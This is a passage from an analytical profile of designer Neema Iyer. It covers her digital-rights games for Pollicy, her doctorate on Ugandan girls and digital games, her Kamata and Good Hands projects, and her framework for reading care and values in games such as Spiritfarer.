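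Pollicy could run a useful, inexpensive evaluation by asking players and a similar group of non-players, a month after the game, whether they had turned on two-factor authentication or knew how to report an abusive account. For the game about false news, the test should include some true stories, because a player who has learned to distrust everything is no better at telling true stories from false ones. Pollicy still presented both games among its work in 2026, alongside *Where is my data?*, a card game about privacy.

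### Sydney and the doctorate

Iyer stepped down as Pollicy's director in August 2023. She now lives in Sydney, where she takes illustration commissions, coaches women entrepreneurs and publishes her games through STEMToto Studio, which she founded and runs. Her coaching focuses on creativity, automation and delegation. She once complained to Mozilla that she had too many accountability reports to fill in and too little time to draw.

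In March 2025 Iyer began a doctorate at the University of Sydney on gender, technology and education. She wrote in *From Practice to Research* (2025) that it had been "a hard few years within the digital rights and governance space" and that she wanted more joyful and optimistic work, with room for play. She had already complained in 2022 about the amount of pessimism in digital rights. She found it scary to enter a new academic field.

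She also had an academic reason. Much of the research on games comes from Western settings where boys and men are the usual players, and educators have made little use of games based on African girls' experiences.

In her study of girls aged 12 to 18 in Uganda, Iyer asks how gender norms and social circumstances affect teenagers' access to digital games and their experience of playing them. She also asks how styles of play, choices and interactions differ by gender, and how girls see games in relation to learning, working with their peers and social identity. She will presumably need to include boys to compare play by gender, although she describes the project as a study of girls.

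For the fieldwork, Iyer is building *Kamata*, a 3D educational game set on a fictional island called Zimzemba. The player joins a girl named Nia, who clears up waste, makes compost and investigates the source of the island's pollution. Iyer plans to use the game alongside qualitative research with students and teachers. By watching girls play, she can see what they do in the game instead of relying on what they remember or think they ought to say.

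Using her own game has drawbacks. Teenagers may be polite about it to the person who made it. A girl who loses interest may just dislike *Kamata*, which would reveal little about how she feels about games in general. Iyer calls the game localised, but she sets it on the Swahili coast, and Uganda has no coast. The setting is much closer to the players' lives than a European castle would be, but the interviews would have to establish whether they see it as theirs.

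The university accepted her thesis proposal in August 2025. By September she had submitted her ethics applications, so she had probably not started fieldwork. She was also starting on a first paper, which she expected to be about games with female protagonists and how players express care in them.

### Reading games for their values

Iyer wrote a conference abstract, *Games as Feminist Artefacts*, probably for the February 2026 meeting of Australia's games research association, whose papers Burgess (2026) edited as *Proceedings of DiGRAA 2026 UniSC Moreton Bay*. She argues that designers build values into a game's story and also into its mechanics, which are the rules and actions through which a player affects the game, such as fighting, planting or caring for someone. If a studio only replaces a male soldier with a female one, it changes who appears on screen, but the player still spends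 her time shooting.

She therefore examines games in three layers. The first is narrative, including how the story treats girlhood, motherhood and community. The second is the mechanics, or rules, and the dynamics that emerge when people play by them. The third is aesthetics and worldbuilding, including where the game takes place and whether it resists European defaults.

Iyer adapted these layers from a 2004 framework by Robin Hunicke, Marc LeBlanc and Robert Zubek, who divided games into mechanics, dynamics and aesthetics. They used "aesthetics" to mean the emotions a game produces in its player, whereas Iyer uses it to mean the look and setting of the game's world. Her version is better suited to questions about culture, but it covers players' reactions less fully, and she will need those when she interviews girls in Uganda.

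Her main case studies are *Mutazione*, a coming-of-age story about ecology and healing between generations; *Never Alone*, in which an Iñupiat girl and a fox depend on each other; and *Spiritfarer*, a 2020 game by the Montreal studio Thunder Lotus about caring for the dead. She writes only one line about *Spiritfarer*, on how caregiving turns death into a "relational, emotional process", but her three layers are easy to apply to the rest of the game.

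*Spiritfarer* follows Stella, a young woman who takes over from Charon as ferryman of the dead and gets to know her passengers before they leave for good. She builds them cabins, grows food, cooks the dishes they like and hugs them. When a passenger is ready, the player has to take them to a gate called the Everdoor and say goodbye. Much of the emotional effect comes from the mechanics, because the player loses someone they have spent hours looking after. The game does less well on the third layer. Charon comes from Greek myth, which makes it an odd choice for a study that favours settings outside the dominant cultures. *Never Alone*, which draws on Iñupiat storytelling, fits much better.

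Iyer warns that although care can be an alternative to conquest, games about caring can also repeat the norm that confines women and girls to nurturing roles. She wants designers to ask whose labour a game shows and how it values that labour, and to try other mechanics, such as collective resistance. This criticism could apply to *Spiritfarer*, where Stella does most of the work on board and her passengers leave once she has done it well. A player could see this as an honest picture of caring work, or as praise for a woman who never stops serving others.

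The choice of games limits what the framework can show. Iyer selected games partly for their focus on community and ecology, so it is unsurprising that she found ecology to be a shared feature. She also excluded casual games, which people play in short sessions, because she considered them to lack depth of theme or story. By her own account, these games often rely on feminised routines of care and repetition, so her warning matters most for them.

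### Sticky Web and Good Hands

Iyer's recent games are close to her research. *Sticky Web* reworks *Digital SafeTea* into a story about one family's encounters with online risks and disinformation. *Good Hands* returns to Zimzemba, where Nia helps her elderly neighbour, Aunty Zubeida, restore an overgrown seaside garden. Watermelo's *Good Hands announced for PC with hand-drawn puzzles about care and migration* describes it as Iyer's first commercial game.

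The player sorts, plants, prunes and tidies in more than 100 puzzles while gradually learning about Zubeida's life. In Probably Game's interview *Good Hands*, Iyer, the game's developer, said she wanted players to understand that many economic migrants would have chosen to stay at home. She connected the end of a growing season, when gardeners pull up their plants, with the grief of living far away. She also cut any puzzle that she had to be in the room to explain. Doing the same should help with *Kamata*, which Ugandan teenagers will have to understand without her help if schools are ever to use it widely.

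*Good Hands* will be sold on Steam, where its page once listed a release date of 22 September 2026. Williams (2026) reported in *Good Hands* that Iyer now plans to release the game in the first quarter of 2027. Sales and reviews will then give her some public evidence of how players respond, which the Pollicy games largely lacked, though players can enjoy a game about migration without changing their views of migrants.

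Iyer's warning about care applies to both of Nia's games. In *Good Hands*, Nia tidies an old woman's garden, and in *Kamata* she cleans up an island's rubbish. *Good Hands* partly addresses the criticism by rewarding the work with Zubeida's history, which makes the old woman more than someone who needs help. Whether *Kamata* addresses it depends on how the pollution mystery ends. If Nia finds the source and keeps picking up the waste, she will be doing the unpaid cleaning that girls already do. The game will include the collective resistance that Iyer recommends if Nia and her neighbours can make the polluter stop.
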